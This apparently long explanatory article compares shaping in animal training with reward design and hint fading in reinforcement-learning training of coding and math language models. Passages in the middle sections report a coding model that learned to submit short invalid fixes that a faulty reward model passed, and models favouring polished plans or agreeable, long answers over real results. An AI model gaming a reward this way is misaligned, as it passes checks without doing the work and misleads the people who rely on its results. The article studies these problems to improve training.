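# How to Withdraw Approval for Partial Progress as a Trained AI Becomes Competent

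## Approval for partial progress in animal training and in AI training

Intermediate approval is positive feedback for a step towards a task, given before the learner can do the whole task. For example, an animal trainer who wants a pigeon to touch a target may first feed it for turning towards the target, and AI developers may reward a coding program for completing part of a repair. Both do this because a complex behaviour may never occur by chance, which would leave them with nothing to reward. However, the approval also gives the learner a reason to keep repeating the partial step, which is rewarded and easier than the whole task. The trainer therefore has to withdraw the approval at some point, and the timing and method matter a good deal.

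Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from operant conditioning, the branch of psychology that studies how the consequences of behaviour change its frequency. AI developers draw on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and numerical reward. The two fields share some words, which do not always mean the same thing in both.

### Shaping a pigeon's peck

In operant conditioning, reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Food counts as reinforcement if a hungry pigeon then does more of whatever it was doing when the food came, and a trainer can find that out only by trying. Extinction means both ending reinforcement for a response and the resulting decline in that response. A pigeon that has learned to lift its head for food does so less and less often once the food stops. A single feeding can noticeably raise the frequency of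 a response, but extinction may take hours. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner observed that pigeons would turn away from the apparatus, coo and flap their wings when they were no longer fed.

Shaping, Skinner's method for building new behaviour, uses both processes. It trains a behaviour by reinforcing closer and closer approximations to it. A trainer who waits for a pigeon to peck a particular spot on its cage wall may wait for hours, days or weeks. Skinner first gave the bird food when it turned slightly towards the spot from any part of the cage, which made turning more frequent. He then withheld food until the bird moved a little towards the spot. After that he fed it only in positions closer and closer to the spot, then only when its head moved forward, and finally only when its beak touched the spot. A hungry bird that already knew the cage and the food tray usually learned to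 peck the spot in two or three minutes, even if it had almost no chance of doing so at the start.

The criterion is the standard a response must meet to earn approval at a given stage. In Skinner's simplest demonstration, the trainer picks a line on the far side of the cage and feeds the pigeon whenever its head rises above the line. Head height varies, so as crossings become common, some go well above the line, and the trainer can move the line up and feed only those. Each move reinforces the higher movements and puts the lower ones on extinction, so the trainer withdraws approval for partial progress at every stage of shaping, not just after it ends. Skinner left the size and timing of each rise to the trainer's judgment, though later researchers wrote explicit rules, such as the percentile rule, which sets the criterion from the learner's own recent responses.

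Reinforcement also has to be fast. In *How to Teach Animals*, a 1951 magazine article for people training animals at home, Skinner warned that a delay of even one second between behaviour and reinforcement destroys much of the effect. Trainers can't deliver food that fast, so he recommended a conditioned reinforcer, a signal such as the click of a toy "cricket", which reinforces because the trainer has repeatedly followed it with food. Skinner counted attention, affection and approval among the reinforcers that work on people.

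*The World's First Look at Shaping*, by Peterson, traces shaping by hand to 1943, when Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill. Skinner's 1951 article was the first to use the word "shaping" in print. It told readers how to make a dog raise its head and turn in a kind of dance, which Skinner had probably never tried. A journalist challenged him to demonstrate the method and brought a Dalmatian. Within twenty minutes Skinner had the dog running up a wall, by rewarding jumps towards higher and higher stripes. Peterson adds that Dalmatians are keen jumpers, and that the dog may well have been jumping at the stripes, which Skinner had put up only to help himself judge height. Later practice is better evidence for shaping than this one dog. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* lists many uses, including by zoo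 staff to take blood samples from grizzly bears and to get antelopes to enter crates reliably.

### How human-feedback training works

A language model already has many abilities when human-feedback training begins, because its developers have trained it to predict a very large body of text. Human-feedback training changes how the model uses those abilities by adjusting its policy, the function that assigns a probability to each action it could take in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's request, or prompt, and developers usually treat the whole answer as one action.

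The process runs in a loop, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. The model answers a prompt, often more than once. People then judge the answers. Most often they say which of two they prefer, although Lambert also describes scores from one to five and the thumbs-up buttons in public chatbots. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply one by one, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts what the people would say. It gives each answer a score r, and it takes the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 to be

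P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the probability to about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until its probabilities fit the preferences that people recorded. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. Preferring one bad answer to another is therefore approval for partial progress, whether or not anyone planned it.

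In the last part of the loop, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of these algorithms compare an answer's score with the average score the current policy would get, and the difference is called the advantage. Developers usually also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, to limit how far the model changes in order to raise its score. The loop then repeats.

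The early version of this recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, used only 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and 31,000 to train against it, according to Lambert. Recipes in 2026 have many more stages, and much of the training uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, instead of a model of human preferences.

Like reinforcement for the pigeon, the update makes behaviour with good consequences more frequent. But the score is a number used to calculate changes to the model's parameters, not something the model receives as a pigeon receives food. Its effect depends on the formula that the developers choose.

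Developers also choose which parts of the work to score. An outcome reward scores only the finished result. For example, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives its bug-fixing model +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise. A process reward scores individual steps, and it may come from a reward model trained on people's marks for each step. Lambert notes that these marks record whether a step is correct, which does not necessarily show whether the model is on the right path.

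### A coding model with three payments

Consider an invented case. Developers are training a model to repair bugs in real software, and in each attempt the model can earn up to three payments:

| What the model does | Payment | Kind of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug, by writing a test that fails because of it | 0.2 | process |
| Writes a plausible repair plan | 0.2 | process |
| Produces a fix that passes every test | 1 | outcome |

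The rewards add up, so an attempt that ends with a good plan but no fix earns 0.4, and a complete attempt earns 1.4. A computer can check the reproduction and the fix by running code, but a person or a reward model has to assess whether the plan looks plausible.

*SWE-Ladder* (2026) divides bug repair into similar stages (locating the faulty code, reproducing the failure and writing the patch) and introduces them in training one at a time. Its measurements also show that rewarding only the outcome does not consistently improve the steps before it.

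Developers reward partial progress because a model that almost never completes a task otherwise gets too little feedback to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run with this problem. The model had 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, and the tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public software projects. The model attempted each bug several times, and the training method learned from the differences in reward among those attempts. Since the model hardly ever fixed anything, nearly every group of attempts scored all zeros, leaving no differences to learn from. The developers made the run stable, but at the end only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Stronger models can fix many such bugs, but the problem returns whenever developers move to tasks beyond their model's ability. It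 also arose in *T1* (2026), where the model worked through long tasks on a computer's command line. Many attempts met some of a task's requirements and still scored zero, so the developers began to reward each automatic check that an attempt passed.

Rewarding steps does not always get learning started, however. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model on a graph-search puzzle that it never solved at first. They tried denser rewards, incentives for variety and better ways of assigning credit to steps, but the model still failed every time. It began to succeed when they added easier puzzles to the training set. The result comes from one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods because the official code was unavailable. Still, it suggests that a model learning to fix bugs could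 practise on easier ones and be rewarded only for complete repairs, which would leave no approval for partial work to withdraw later.

Some process reward may also be worth keeping after the model becomes competent, if the aim is tidy, efficient work as well as working code. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) objects that a reward based only on tests treats two successful attempts as equal, even if one finds the fault directly and the other makes needless file reads and test runs. *SWE-MILE* (2026) adds that rewarding only the final patch makes it hard to identify the useful steps in a failed attempt.

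The two rewards of 0.2, for reproducing the bug and for a decent plan, become less useful as the model improves. Suppose the model at first fixes one bug in 200 attempts. The reward for fixes then adds an average of 0.005 per attempt, while the other two can add up to 0.4, so the model learns almost entirely from them. Later, when it fixes nine bugs in ten, nearly every attempt includes a reproduction and a decent plan. The small rewards then barely distinguish one attempt from another, and mostly favor the occasional attempt with a good-looking plan but no fix. They stop being useful somewhere between those two points, but the rewards themselves don't show when to end them.

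### Too long, too early, or for the wrong step

Approval for partial progress can continue for too long. If Skinner had kept feeding the pigeon for every turn towards the spot, it would have had no reason to cross the cage. He saw the same problem in families where an indulgent parent keeps rewarding baby talk into adolescence. In the coding case the danger is less obvious, because a complete repair always earns more reward than a good plan. The two small rewards can still give the model a reason to stop short, because each attempt has a limited number of turns, and turns used to polish the plan can't be used to write the patch. When the patch will probably fail anyway, polishing the plan can earn more reward on average.

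The opposite mistake is to end approval too early. In Skinner's home experiment, the dog first gets food for facing a cupboard and then only for moving nearer to it. Skinner warned that a trainer who withholds food too long at this point may lose the facing as well, and advised going back to re-establish it. Suppose the coding model's developers cancel both small rewards for partial progress while only one in 200 of its attempts fixes a bug. If it makes eight independent attempts at each bug, about 96 in every 100 groups of eight will contain no fix, so almost all the rewards will be zero again.

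The third failure is approving the wrong step, which no change of timing will fix. Shaping works just as well on unwanted behaviour. Once the dog has linked the click with food, it begs, and a trainer who clicks while it is close by and staring will teach it to stare. Skinner also described a busy mother who answers her child only when the child raises its voice, gets used to the new volume, and then answers only louder calls. She is raising a criterion, as the trainer does with the dog's head, and is teaching the child to shout.

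Something similar happened to a coding model in *SWE-World* (2026), which replaced real test runs with a reward model that predicted their results. In one run, the reward model made its predictions without first reasoning in writing, and it passed some short, invalid fixes as correct. After about twenty training steps, the coding model's attempts became drastically shorter because it had learned to submit such fixes. In the main run, the reward model reasoned first, and reward rose steadily without this collapse. Human judges make comparable mistakes. The biases Lambert lists include favouring long answers and answers that agree with the person asking, and a reward model trained on human judgements can pass these biases on to the model it trains.

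In the invented case, the model earns approval for plausible plans, but a plausible plan can be useless. On a chart of rewards, a model that learns to write useless plans will look just like one whose approval for plans has gone on too long, because both produce many plans and few fixes. One way to tell the cases apart is to have a competent programmer carry out a sample of the plans. If the plans work, the developers should look at when the approval ends. If they don't, the developers need to change what earns approval.

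Animal training might help with decisions about withdrawing approval for an AI's partial progress. Trainers and experimenters have been withdrawing this kind of approval since the 1940s and measuring what the learner does next, and some writers have already proposed applying their methods to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. But the comparison might mislead, because a pigeon that stops getting food is still hungry and tries something else, whereas a language model in training changes only according to its update formula.

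## Four ways to withdraw approval, and the separate matter of fading help

"Phasing out feedback" can mean any of four operations. Raising the criterion means still giving approval, but only for a better response. Thinning the schedule means approving the same response less often, such as every fourth time. Stopping reinforcement means ending approval whatever the learner does. Handing over also ends the trainer's approval, but when the behaviour's own result can sustain it. For example, a dog that learned to push through a door flap for food may keep using the flap because it leads to the garden.

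### The four operations applied to a coding model

In the invented bug-repair case, the developers give a reward of 0.2 for a plausible plan. Suppose a reviewer can tell vague plans, which name only the faulty file, from precise ones, which also name the faulty function and the change it needs. So far the developers have rewarded both. The table shows how much each kind of plan adds to the model's reward after each operation. The first three rows count only the reward for the plan itself.

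| Operation | Vague plan | Precise plan |
|---|---|---|
| No change yet | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Raising the criterion to precise plans | 0 | 0.2 |
| Thinning to one attempt in four | 0.05 on average | 0.05 on average |
| Stopping, when plans make no difference to the repair | 0 | 0 |
| Handing over, when a precise plan makes a repair 30 percentage points likelier | 0 | 0.3 on average, from the tests |

Raising the criterion teaches the model to plan more precisely, because precise plans now get more reward than vague ones. Thinning can't teach that, since it cuts the reward for both kinds equally. If the developers choose which attempts to reward at random, and their algorithm doesn't rescale rewards, thinning has the same average effect on the model as giving a reward of 0.05 every time, but with more random variation.

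Stopping and handing over require the same code change, which is to delete the 0.2 reward for a precise plan. They differ in whether the reward of 1 for passing the tests still encourages precise plans afterwards. If a precise plan raises the chance of a repair from 40% to 70%, it still adds an average of 0.3 to the reward, more than the 0.2 that was deleted. If the model fixes only one bug in 200, a precise plan might double its chances and still add just 0.005, so deleting the 0.2 at that stage would in practice be stopping. The developers can check beforehand by giving the model precise plans for some bugs and vague plans for others, and comparing how often the repairs pass.

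Behaviour analysts have a similar problem with names. *Gradual Change Procedures in Behavior Analysis* (2022) points out that they use "stimulus fading", "delay fading" and "demand fading" for procedures that work differently, while "leaning" and "demand fading" can describe procedures that work alike. The paper proposes sorting all gradual procedures by whether the trainer changes the cues before a response, the response required, or the reinforcement that follows. Fading, in the sense used here, changes the cues, raising the criterion changes the required response, and thinning changes the reinforcement. Stopping and handing over also change the reinforcement, but a trainer can do either in one step, in which case it isn't a gradual procedure.

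### Fading removes help before the response

Fading is the gradual removal of prompts or other help given to the learner before it responds. A trainer may lure a dog into lying down by moving a hand to the floor, then make the gesture smaller each time until a word is enough. The dog can get food for every success throughout, so the trainer withdraws help without withdrawing approval. In the coding case, the developers could name the faulty file in the model's instructions at first, later name only the folder, and finally name nothing, while keeping all three rewards unchanged.

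In the classic experiments, the American psychologist Herbert Terrace trained pigeons in 1963 to peck a key when it was red and leave it alone when it was green. In the usual method, the bird first learns to peck at red and then sees green at full brightness, which it pecks many times before it stops. Terrace introduced the second stimulus almost at once, but began with a dark key, which pigeons seldom peck, shown for only a few seconds. He gradually made the key greener and brighter and showed it for longer, and his birds learned the difference with hardly any errors. He then laid a vertical line over the red and a horizontal line over the green, and slowly dimmed the colours until only the lines remained. These birds kept responding correctly, whereas birds that lost the colours abruptly made errors.

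Teachers of people with learning disabilities use the same idea with prompts, in one of two orders. Most-to-least prompting begins with full help, such as guiding the learner's hand, then moves to a touch on the arm, then to pointing, and finally to no help. This prevents errors, but the teacher may keep helping after the learner no longer needs it. Least-to-most prompting begins each attempt with no help and adds some only if the learner hesitates or goes wrong. The teacher can see at every attempt what the learner can do alone, but the learner makes more errors.

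In either order, the teacher needs to know whether the learner is now responding to the task itself rather than to the prompt. The teacher can test this directly by presenting the task without the prompt. A learner who succeeds only with the prompt, or who waits for it, is prompt-dependent. Approval can contribute to this dependence when prompted and unprompted answers earn the same praise, because the learner then loses no praise by waiting for help. Teachers therefore often save the better reward for unaided answers.

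### Hints in language-model training

Several groups have tried very similar procedures on language models. The models were training on math problems they almost never solved, so nearly all their attempts scored zero. The researchers added part of a worked solution to the problem as a hint, but still gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then tested the models without hints.

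In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on hard problems. The model saw the first half of each solution for 100 training steps, then only the first quarter for the next 1,900. Another copy saw half of each solution for all 2,000 steps. The original model averaged 53.1% on five sets of competition problems without hints, the copy trained with constant hints 60.3%, and the one trained with reduced hints 63.3%. So the model trained with constant hints could still do well without them, and about 7 of the 10 points gained came without any fading. The comparison can't separate the effect of reducing the hints from the effect of using shorter ones for most of the run. A final stage with no hints brought no further gain.

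The choice of step 100 for the switch was based on the training curves, where the outputs of the copy that always saw half the solution began to grow less varied at about that point. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, used the number of attempts to decide when to remove help. They had a stronger model break each solution into steps and score each step's importance, then gave the learner the most important steps as hints. After a set number of attempts at a problem, they removed the least important remaining hint, and they repeated this until none was left. The result was similar, with an average of 62.6% on six test sets without hints, compared with 60.8% when the hints stayed throughout and 55.5% for the original model. The choice of hints made more difference than their removal, since showing the first half of each solution instead of the important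 steps gave only 56.5%.

Counting attempts doesn't measure whether the learner has improved. Fang and colleagues accept this as a compromise, because a schedule based on mastery would require testing the model on every problem as it trained.

Constant hints hurt a model's performance in a study of mathematics in languages other than English. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANG*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with *QuestA*'s fixed hints, translated into several languages. It earned more reward in training than a model that never saw hints, but did worse on tests without hints, where its answers grew longer and more repetitive. This is the prompt dependence teachers describe, and the rising training reward hid it. Fan and colleagues think the problem is greatest in languages with little training data, where the model rarely succeeds without help.

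Their remedy combines a timetable with a measure of success. At training step t, the model sees this share of the worked reasoning:

share = ½ × (1 + cos(πt / T))

The model sees the whole hint at the start, half of it midway and none from step T onwards. The hints shrink slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, which worked better in the researchers' tests than a straight-line or exponential decline. The researchers also sorted the languages into three groups by how much training text exists, and ended the hints for a group once enough of its problems produced at least one attempt with above-average reward. With a threshold of 0.4, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 28.6% of one set of test problems correctly while reasoning in the right language, compared with 26.3% for a model trained with the same language reward but no hints.

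Lowering the threshold to 0.3 ended the hints sooner and reduced the score on a second test set in all three groups of languages. In the group with the most training text, the score fell from 25.1 to 17.8. Fan and colleagues write that early removal favours these languages, but their own figures contradict this. Unlike a teacher's test, their trigger counts successes that the model achieves while it can still see a hint, so a model that has come to rely on hints could satisfy the trigger.

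Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, let the model try first, much as in least-to-most prompting. The model makes eight attempts without help. A second model writes a hint only if all eight fail, using one of the failed attempts and the correct solution. Help therefore stops for any problem the model can solve at least once in eight tries, and returns if all eight attempts fail again.

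The same paper offers a way to measure dependence on a hint. For a correct answer that the model wrote with a hint, its hint reliance is

reliance = log P(answer | question and hint) − log P(answer | question).

P is the probability that the model gives to that whole answer. Reliance is zero if the hint made the answer no likelier, and large if the model would hardly ever have written it alone. Averaged over correct hinted answers, reliance sets a minimum for success without the hint:

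success without hint ≥ success with hint × e^(−average reliance).

This follows because average reliance is the sum of two terms. One is the logarithm of the ratio of the hinted success rate to the unhinted one. The other measures how much the hint changes which correct answers the model tends to write, and it can't be negative. If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and average reliance is 2.3, it must succeed at least 5% of the time without one. The guarantee is weak for long answers, since small differences at each word add up to a large total. In training, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the answer's length, which makes the measure practical but loses the guarantee.

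They used that measure to reward the second model for hints that produced a mixture of successes and failures with low reliance. When they left reliance out of the reward, the learner's dependence on hints climbed steadily during training. Including it raised the average mathematics score without hints from 23.7% to 24.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 42.7% to 44.2% for a larger one. Training without any hints gave 21.9% and 41.1%. These gains are modest, and the researchers reported each model at the point in training where its test score was highest. The hints changed more noticeably. For one geometry problem, the version that ignored reliance wrote 108 words setting up the algebra, and the learner then succeeded 38% of the time. The version that penalised reliance suggested a general approach in 18 words, which was better for learning even though the learner succeeded just 13%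 of the time when using it.

A model may also avoid becoming dependent on hints without a schedule for removing them. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on hard problems, both in their original form and with a short opening from a human solution. What the model learned with the opening carried over to the original problems, and its single-attempt success rate on competition tests reached as much as 58%, compared with 48% for the starting model. Qu and colleagues suggest that hinted attempts lead the model through intermediate situations it can also reach alone, so it can use what it learns there without hints. They also found that the model solved fewer hard problems when easy ones were mixed into its training than when it trained on hard ones alone. This conflicts with the graph-search result of Prakash and Buvanesh, and makes easier bugs a less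 certain substitute for rewarding partial work.

Together, these experiments give good support for testing without hints throughout training, but weaker support for any particular timetable. They used fairly small models and mostly mathematics, where a short hint can supply the one missing idea. A bug repair with dozens of actions may need help at several points.

### How a click gains and loses its force

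Handing over depends on a second consequence that can sustain the behaviour once the trainer's approval ends. In clicker training, the click can gain this power and lose it again. Trainers call the first pairings of click and food "charging the clicker". In *The click is not the trick* (Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, 2021), each puppy in the clicker group heard 20 clicks, each followed by a piece of hot dog, before training began.

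A click gradually stops working as a reinforcer if food no longer follows it. *What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment in which Skinner paired a click with food, then taught rats to press a lever by giving the click alone. Each click taught the rat to press but was also an extinction trial for the click, because no food followed. Bailey, drawing on a career of more than 60 years, also warns in the lecture slides *The Principles Of Operant Conditioning, or Animal Training* that these signals weaken when the trainer doesn't pair them with something like food. For this reason, some trainers give food even after clicking by mistake.

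Trainers differ in what they do once the animal knows the behaviour. Dorey and Cox (2018) report in *Function matters* that dog trainers typically drop the click first, give food alone for a while, and then give food only some of the time. Zoo trainers more often keep the click and follow only some clicks with food. Both practices still rely on food from the trainer rather than on the behaviour's own result. For that result to maintain the behaviour, the animal has to get something from the behaviour itself, as the dog does from the door flap.

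The evidence that a click improves training is surprisingly thin. Gilchrist and colleagues divided puppies at a shelter at random among three methods: food alone, a spoken sound followed by food, and a click followed by food. They ran three experiments:

- With 89 puppies, they trained sitting for longer and longer. Food alone produced longer sits than the spoken sound with food, and the click group came in between, with no significant difference from either.
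- With 75 puppies, they trained touching a cone with the nose while the trainer stood farther and farther away. The methods did not differ significantly.
- With 90 puppies, they trained touching particular blocks in a row, and again found no significant difference.

The experiments could detect medium-sized effects but might have missed small ones. Food also arrived within about four seconds on average, so the click had little delay to bridge. The cone experiment tested whether a click helps most at a distance. Puppies in the click group got about one step further than those in the spoken-sound group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

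Earlier studies had similar results. Dorey and Cox found five that compared clicker training, or something close to it, with a control, and in four of them the signal did not speed up learning. The exception was a study of dwarf goats, which heard one tone before getting water for correct answers and a different tone for wrong answers, so the improvement could have come from the error signal. Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and calculated a medium effect of 0.77, on a scale where 1 is the highest. But this came from only six studies and compared training with no training, so it shows that clicks with food work, but not whether food alone would have worked as well.

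Dorey and Cox go further and argue that nobody has properly shown the click to be a conditioned reinforcer in ordinary animal training. It might instead signal that food is ready, or draw the animal's attention to what it just did. One of the five studies found that dogs kept touching a cone for longer after the food stopped if they still heard clicks, which looks like reinforcement by the click. But the clicks also made the new situation more like the old one, so the dogs may simply have taken longer to notice the change. Two experiments with horses found no such effect.

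Laboratory work gives firmer evidence that a signal presented close to food comes to influence behaviour, including behaviour the experimenter doesn't want. Dorey and Cox describe an experiment in which pigeons waited a minute for food after a correct peck. A light of one colour came on straight after the peck, and a light of a second colour came on just before the food. After a wrong peck, the colours came in reverse order and no food followed, so the pigeon immediately saw the colour that normally came just before food. The pigeons began to make more wrong pecks.

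### Why a reward model's score is not like a click

A reward model, like a clicker, gives a fast signal in place of something slower and more expensive. The click stands in for food, and the score stands in for a person's judgement. Both signals strengthen whatever behaviour they follow. As Bailey put it, "You get what you click, not what you want". A coding model whose reward model gives high scores to useless plans will learn to write useless plans, much as the pigeons learned the wrong pecks.

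The comparison fails on how the signal gets its force. A click gains force when a trainer pairs it with food, which changes the dog. Fitting a reward model to human preferences changes which answers the reward model scores highly, but it does not change the learner. Developers never exchange a score for anything else, and a score of 2 has the same effect on the update on the first day as it does after a million answers that no human has judged.

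Reward-model scores therefore don't weaken the way clicks do when no food follows. If a trainer keeps clicking without giving food, the click eventually stops working, which limits how much unwanted behaviour it can strengthen. A reward model that no longer matches what people want has no such limit. In *SWE-World*, the reward model that accepted invalid fixes kept rewarding them at full strength while the coding model learned to submit little else. Fresh human judgements can correct which answers score well, but they aren't needed to keep the scores effective.

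The handover also works differently in the two cases. A dog has to discover that the flap leads to the garden, and it may stop using the flap before it finds out. For the coding model, the developers replace one number in a formula with another, and the test results take effect from the next update. But editing the formula can't create the link between a good plan and a working repair. If that link is weak, the tests will reward planning no more than skipping it, however carefully the developers time the change.

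## Raising the standard for approval as skill grows

A trainer can rely on a behaviour's own results to maintain it only once the learner can do it. Until then, trainers usually withdraw approval from the early steps by raising the standard for approval. Skinner left the size and timing of these increases to the trainer's judgment. Later experimenters varied both, and their results support small, slow steps less than a careful trainer might expect.

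### How large the steps should be, and how fast

Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues (1980), in *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, trained pigeons to peck within an area ten inches wide. Only pecks at certain places earned grain, and the experimenters moved those places back and forth across the area. They tried steps from half an inch to three inches, and gave the birds 25 to 400 feedings before each new step. Every step size worked, and larger steps moved the birds' pecks further. Rapid steps did about as well as slow ones, so the researchers recommended fast and fairly large steps.

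Moving the pecks six inches in half-inch steps, with 400 feedings at each step, would take 4,800 feedings. If a trainer can combine the largest steps with the fastest pace, two three-inch steps with 25 feedings each would take only 50.

But these pigeons already knew how to peck and only had to do it somewhere else. Since the location of a peck varies anyway, a bird may occasionally hit the new place even after a large step. A trainer teaching a new movement can't count on that. The useful measure of a step is how often the learner already does what the next criterion requires. If it does so in one attempt out of five, it will earn food again after about five attempts, but if it does so in one out of 200, the trainer has to withhold food for about 200 attempts, and the earlier behavior may disappear in the meantime.

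Withholding food helps bring out new responses. According to Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010), the best-established general finding about variation in behaviour is that it increases during extinction, and experimenters have observed this in pigeons, rats and people. As the old response becomes more varied, the trainer can reward the better versions.

### What remains of a step that earned approval for a long time

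The pigeons that got 400 feedings in one place moved on about as readily as those that got 25, which suggests that rewarding a step for a long time has little lasting effect. But Stokes and Balsam reported in 1991, in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, that components they had rewarded during shaping became part of rats' later bar presses.

The difference probably arises because a new criterion removes only the behaviour it excludes. A pigeon can't peck in two places at once, so each move of the rewarded place put the old pecks on extinction. A rat can keep making an unnecessary movement and still press the bar, so food continues to follow the movement. The same could happen in the bug-repair case if the developers first reward any plan that opens with a summary of the user's complaint, and later reward only plans that name the faulty function. A plan that does both still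 earns the full 0.2, so the new criterion does nothing to discourage the summary.

Timing can also affect what lasts. Stokes, Lai and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of Practice on Variability, Effects of Variability on Transfer*, describe a 2001 experiment by Stokes and Balsam in which students learned a computer game. At some point in training, the students had to play in highly varied ways to earn rewards. The outcome depended on when this requirement began:

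- Students who met it at the very start tried many things but usually failed, so their variety went unrewarded and did not last.
- Students who met it shortly after learning the basics kept up the variety even after the experimenters relaxed the requirement.
- Students who met it later varied their play only while they had to, then went back to the level that had first brought them success.

Stokes and colleagues followed this up with five experiments using a maze game. In one version, the player moves a diamond from the top of a pyramid to the bottom with seven presses of the left or right arrow key, which allows 128 paths. Some players only had to come out at particular exits. Others also had to take a path that differed from their last one, two or five paths. In all five experiments, the researchers found an early period that was best for establishing a level of variety. Players kept that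 level later, whether it was high or low, and those with a high level did better on new tasks.

These experiments measured the variety of people's play rather than its quality, so they are only indirect evidence about when to raise a standard of quality. They do suggest a drawback to approving one narrow version of a step for too long, since the learner may get used to doing it in only a few ways. The trainer then has fewer variations to choose from when raising the standard.

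### The percentile rule

A trainer who plans every step in advance may go too fast for one learner and too slowly for another. The percentile rule avoids this. The trainer ranks the learner's last m responses from worst to best and approves the next one if it beats the response at rank k, where

k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

and w is the share of responses the trainer intends to approve. With m = 9 and w = 0.3, k is 10 × 0.7 = 7, so the next response must beat the seventh of the last nine. It then takes the place of the oldest response in the record, whether or not it earned approval.

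Suppose a trainer uses this rule to teach a dog to stay on a mat for longer. The numbers here are invented:

| Stage | Last nine stays in seconds, in order of length | The next stay must last longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, **8**, 10, 12 | 8 seconds |
| Middle | 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, **18**, 20, 23 | 18 seconds |
| Late | 25, 28, 30, 31, 33, 36, **38**, 41, 45 | 38 seconds |

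A 10-second stay earns food at the early stage but not at the middle stage. The dog still gets food for about three stays in ten throughout. If its performance is roughly steady over ten attempts, the newest stay is equally likely to hold any rank from shortest to longest. It is longer than the seventh shortest of the earlier nine only if it ranks eighth, ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 3 in 10. In general, the probability is (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), which equals w.

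The same reasoning explains why rewarding only a learner's personal bests is harsh. If a learner isn't improving, the chance that its next attempt beats all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). That is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. *K-Schedules Meet Precision Measurement* discusses this problem in precision teaching, a method that tracks how often a student responds in a given time. Rewarding only personal bests in precision teaching makes rewards very rare unless teachers allow exceptions, so the paper proposes percentile schedules instead.

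The rule assumes that the trainer can rank responses by quality, that ties are uncommon, and that recent responses are a fair guide to the next one. The last assumption fails when skill changes quickly. Suppose a learner's scores are normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the average rises by 1 point with every attempt, the rule with m = 9 and w = 0.3 will approve nearly half of its attempts. If the average falls by 1 point each time, the rule will approve only about one in six. These departures from 30% are mostly welcome because they give an improving learner more approval.

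A learner that has stopped improving will still earn approval for the best 30% of its attempts for as long as training lasts. If its work gets worse and stays worse, the criterion falls too, and the trainer will soon approve work that would have failed earlier. The rule also treats a learner that has mastered the task exactly like one that is stuck halfway. A trainer therefore also needs a fixed standard to decide when training is finished and how low the criterion may go.

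The number of responses in the record matters too. If the record is short, a few unusual responses can move the criterion a long way, but if it is long, the criterion lags behind the learner. *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules* (Athens, Vollmer and St Peter Pipkin, 2007) compared records of 5, 10 and 20 observations when using the rule to get four students to keep working for longer. The rule worked best with 20, possibly because with a record of five, a student who loses interest for a few minutes soon faces an easier criterion and can then earn approval just by returning to normal. Four students are too few to settle on a number, and a learner that changes faster may need a shorter record.

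*Shaping in the 21st century* (Galbicka, 1994) recommended percentile schedules to teachers and therapists because different trainers could then apply the same criterion and still fit it to each learner. *Improving social gaze behavior in fragile X syndrome* (Gannon, Britton and colleagues, 2018) reported a trial of this approach with 20 boys who had fragile X syndrome, an inherited condition that often makes people avoid eye contact. The trial set m = 10 and w = 0.5, so to qualify for a token, a boy had to look at the therapist for longer than his median over the last ten attempts. If he did, a computer gave him a token with a probability of one half. Because of the rising criterion and the thinned schedule, the boys earned tokens for only about a quarter of their attempts.

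Six of the ten boys scheduled for 320 attempts improved significantly, compared with three of the ten who had 160. Only the boys with more training also made more eye contact in a later conversation with a stranger. This is good evidence that more practice helped, but weaker evidence for the rule itself, because every boy also got prompts and relaxation exercises, and no group trained with a different way of setting the criterion.

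### Rats that learned to work harder for each pellet

A learner might have no reason to improve if the rule gives it the same share of approval whatever its skill. Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993), in *Response acquisition*, tested this with 30 rats. Each rat could press a left lever as many times as it liked, then ended the trial by pressing a right lever once. At first, a randomly chosen third of each rat's trials ended with a food pellet, and most rats made only about three left presses before switching.

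The experimenters then set a target of 12 left presses and applied the percentile rule. They compared each run of presses with those of the last 24 trials that fell on the same side of the target, and gave food if the new run was among the third closest to the target. The overall chance of food stayed at about one in three. Within about 20 sessions, the average run rose to just over ten presses.

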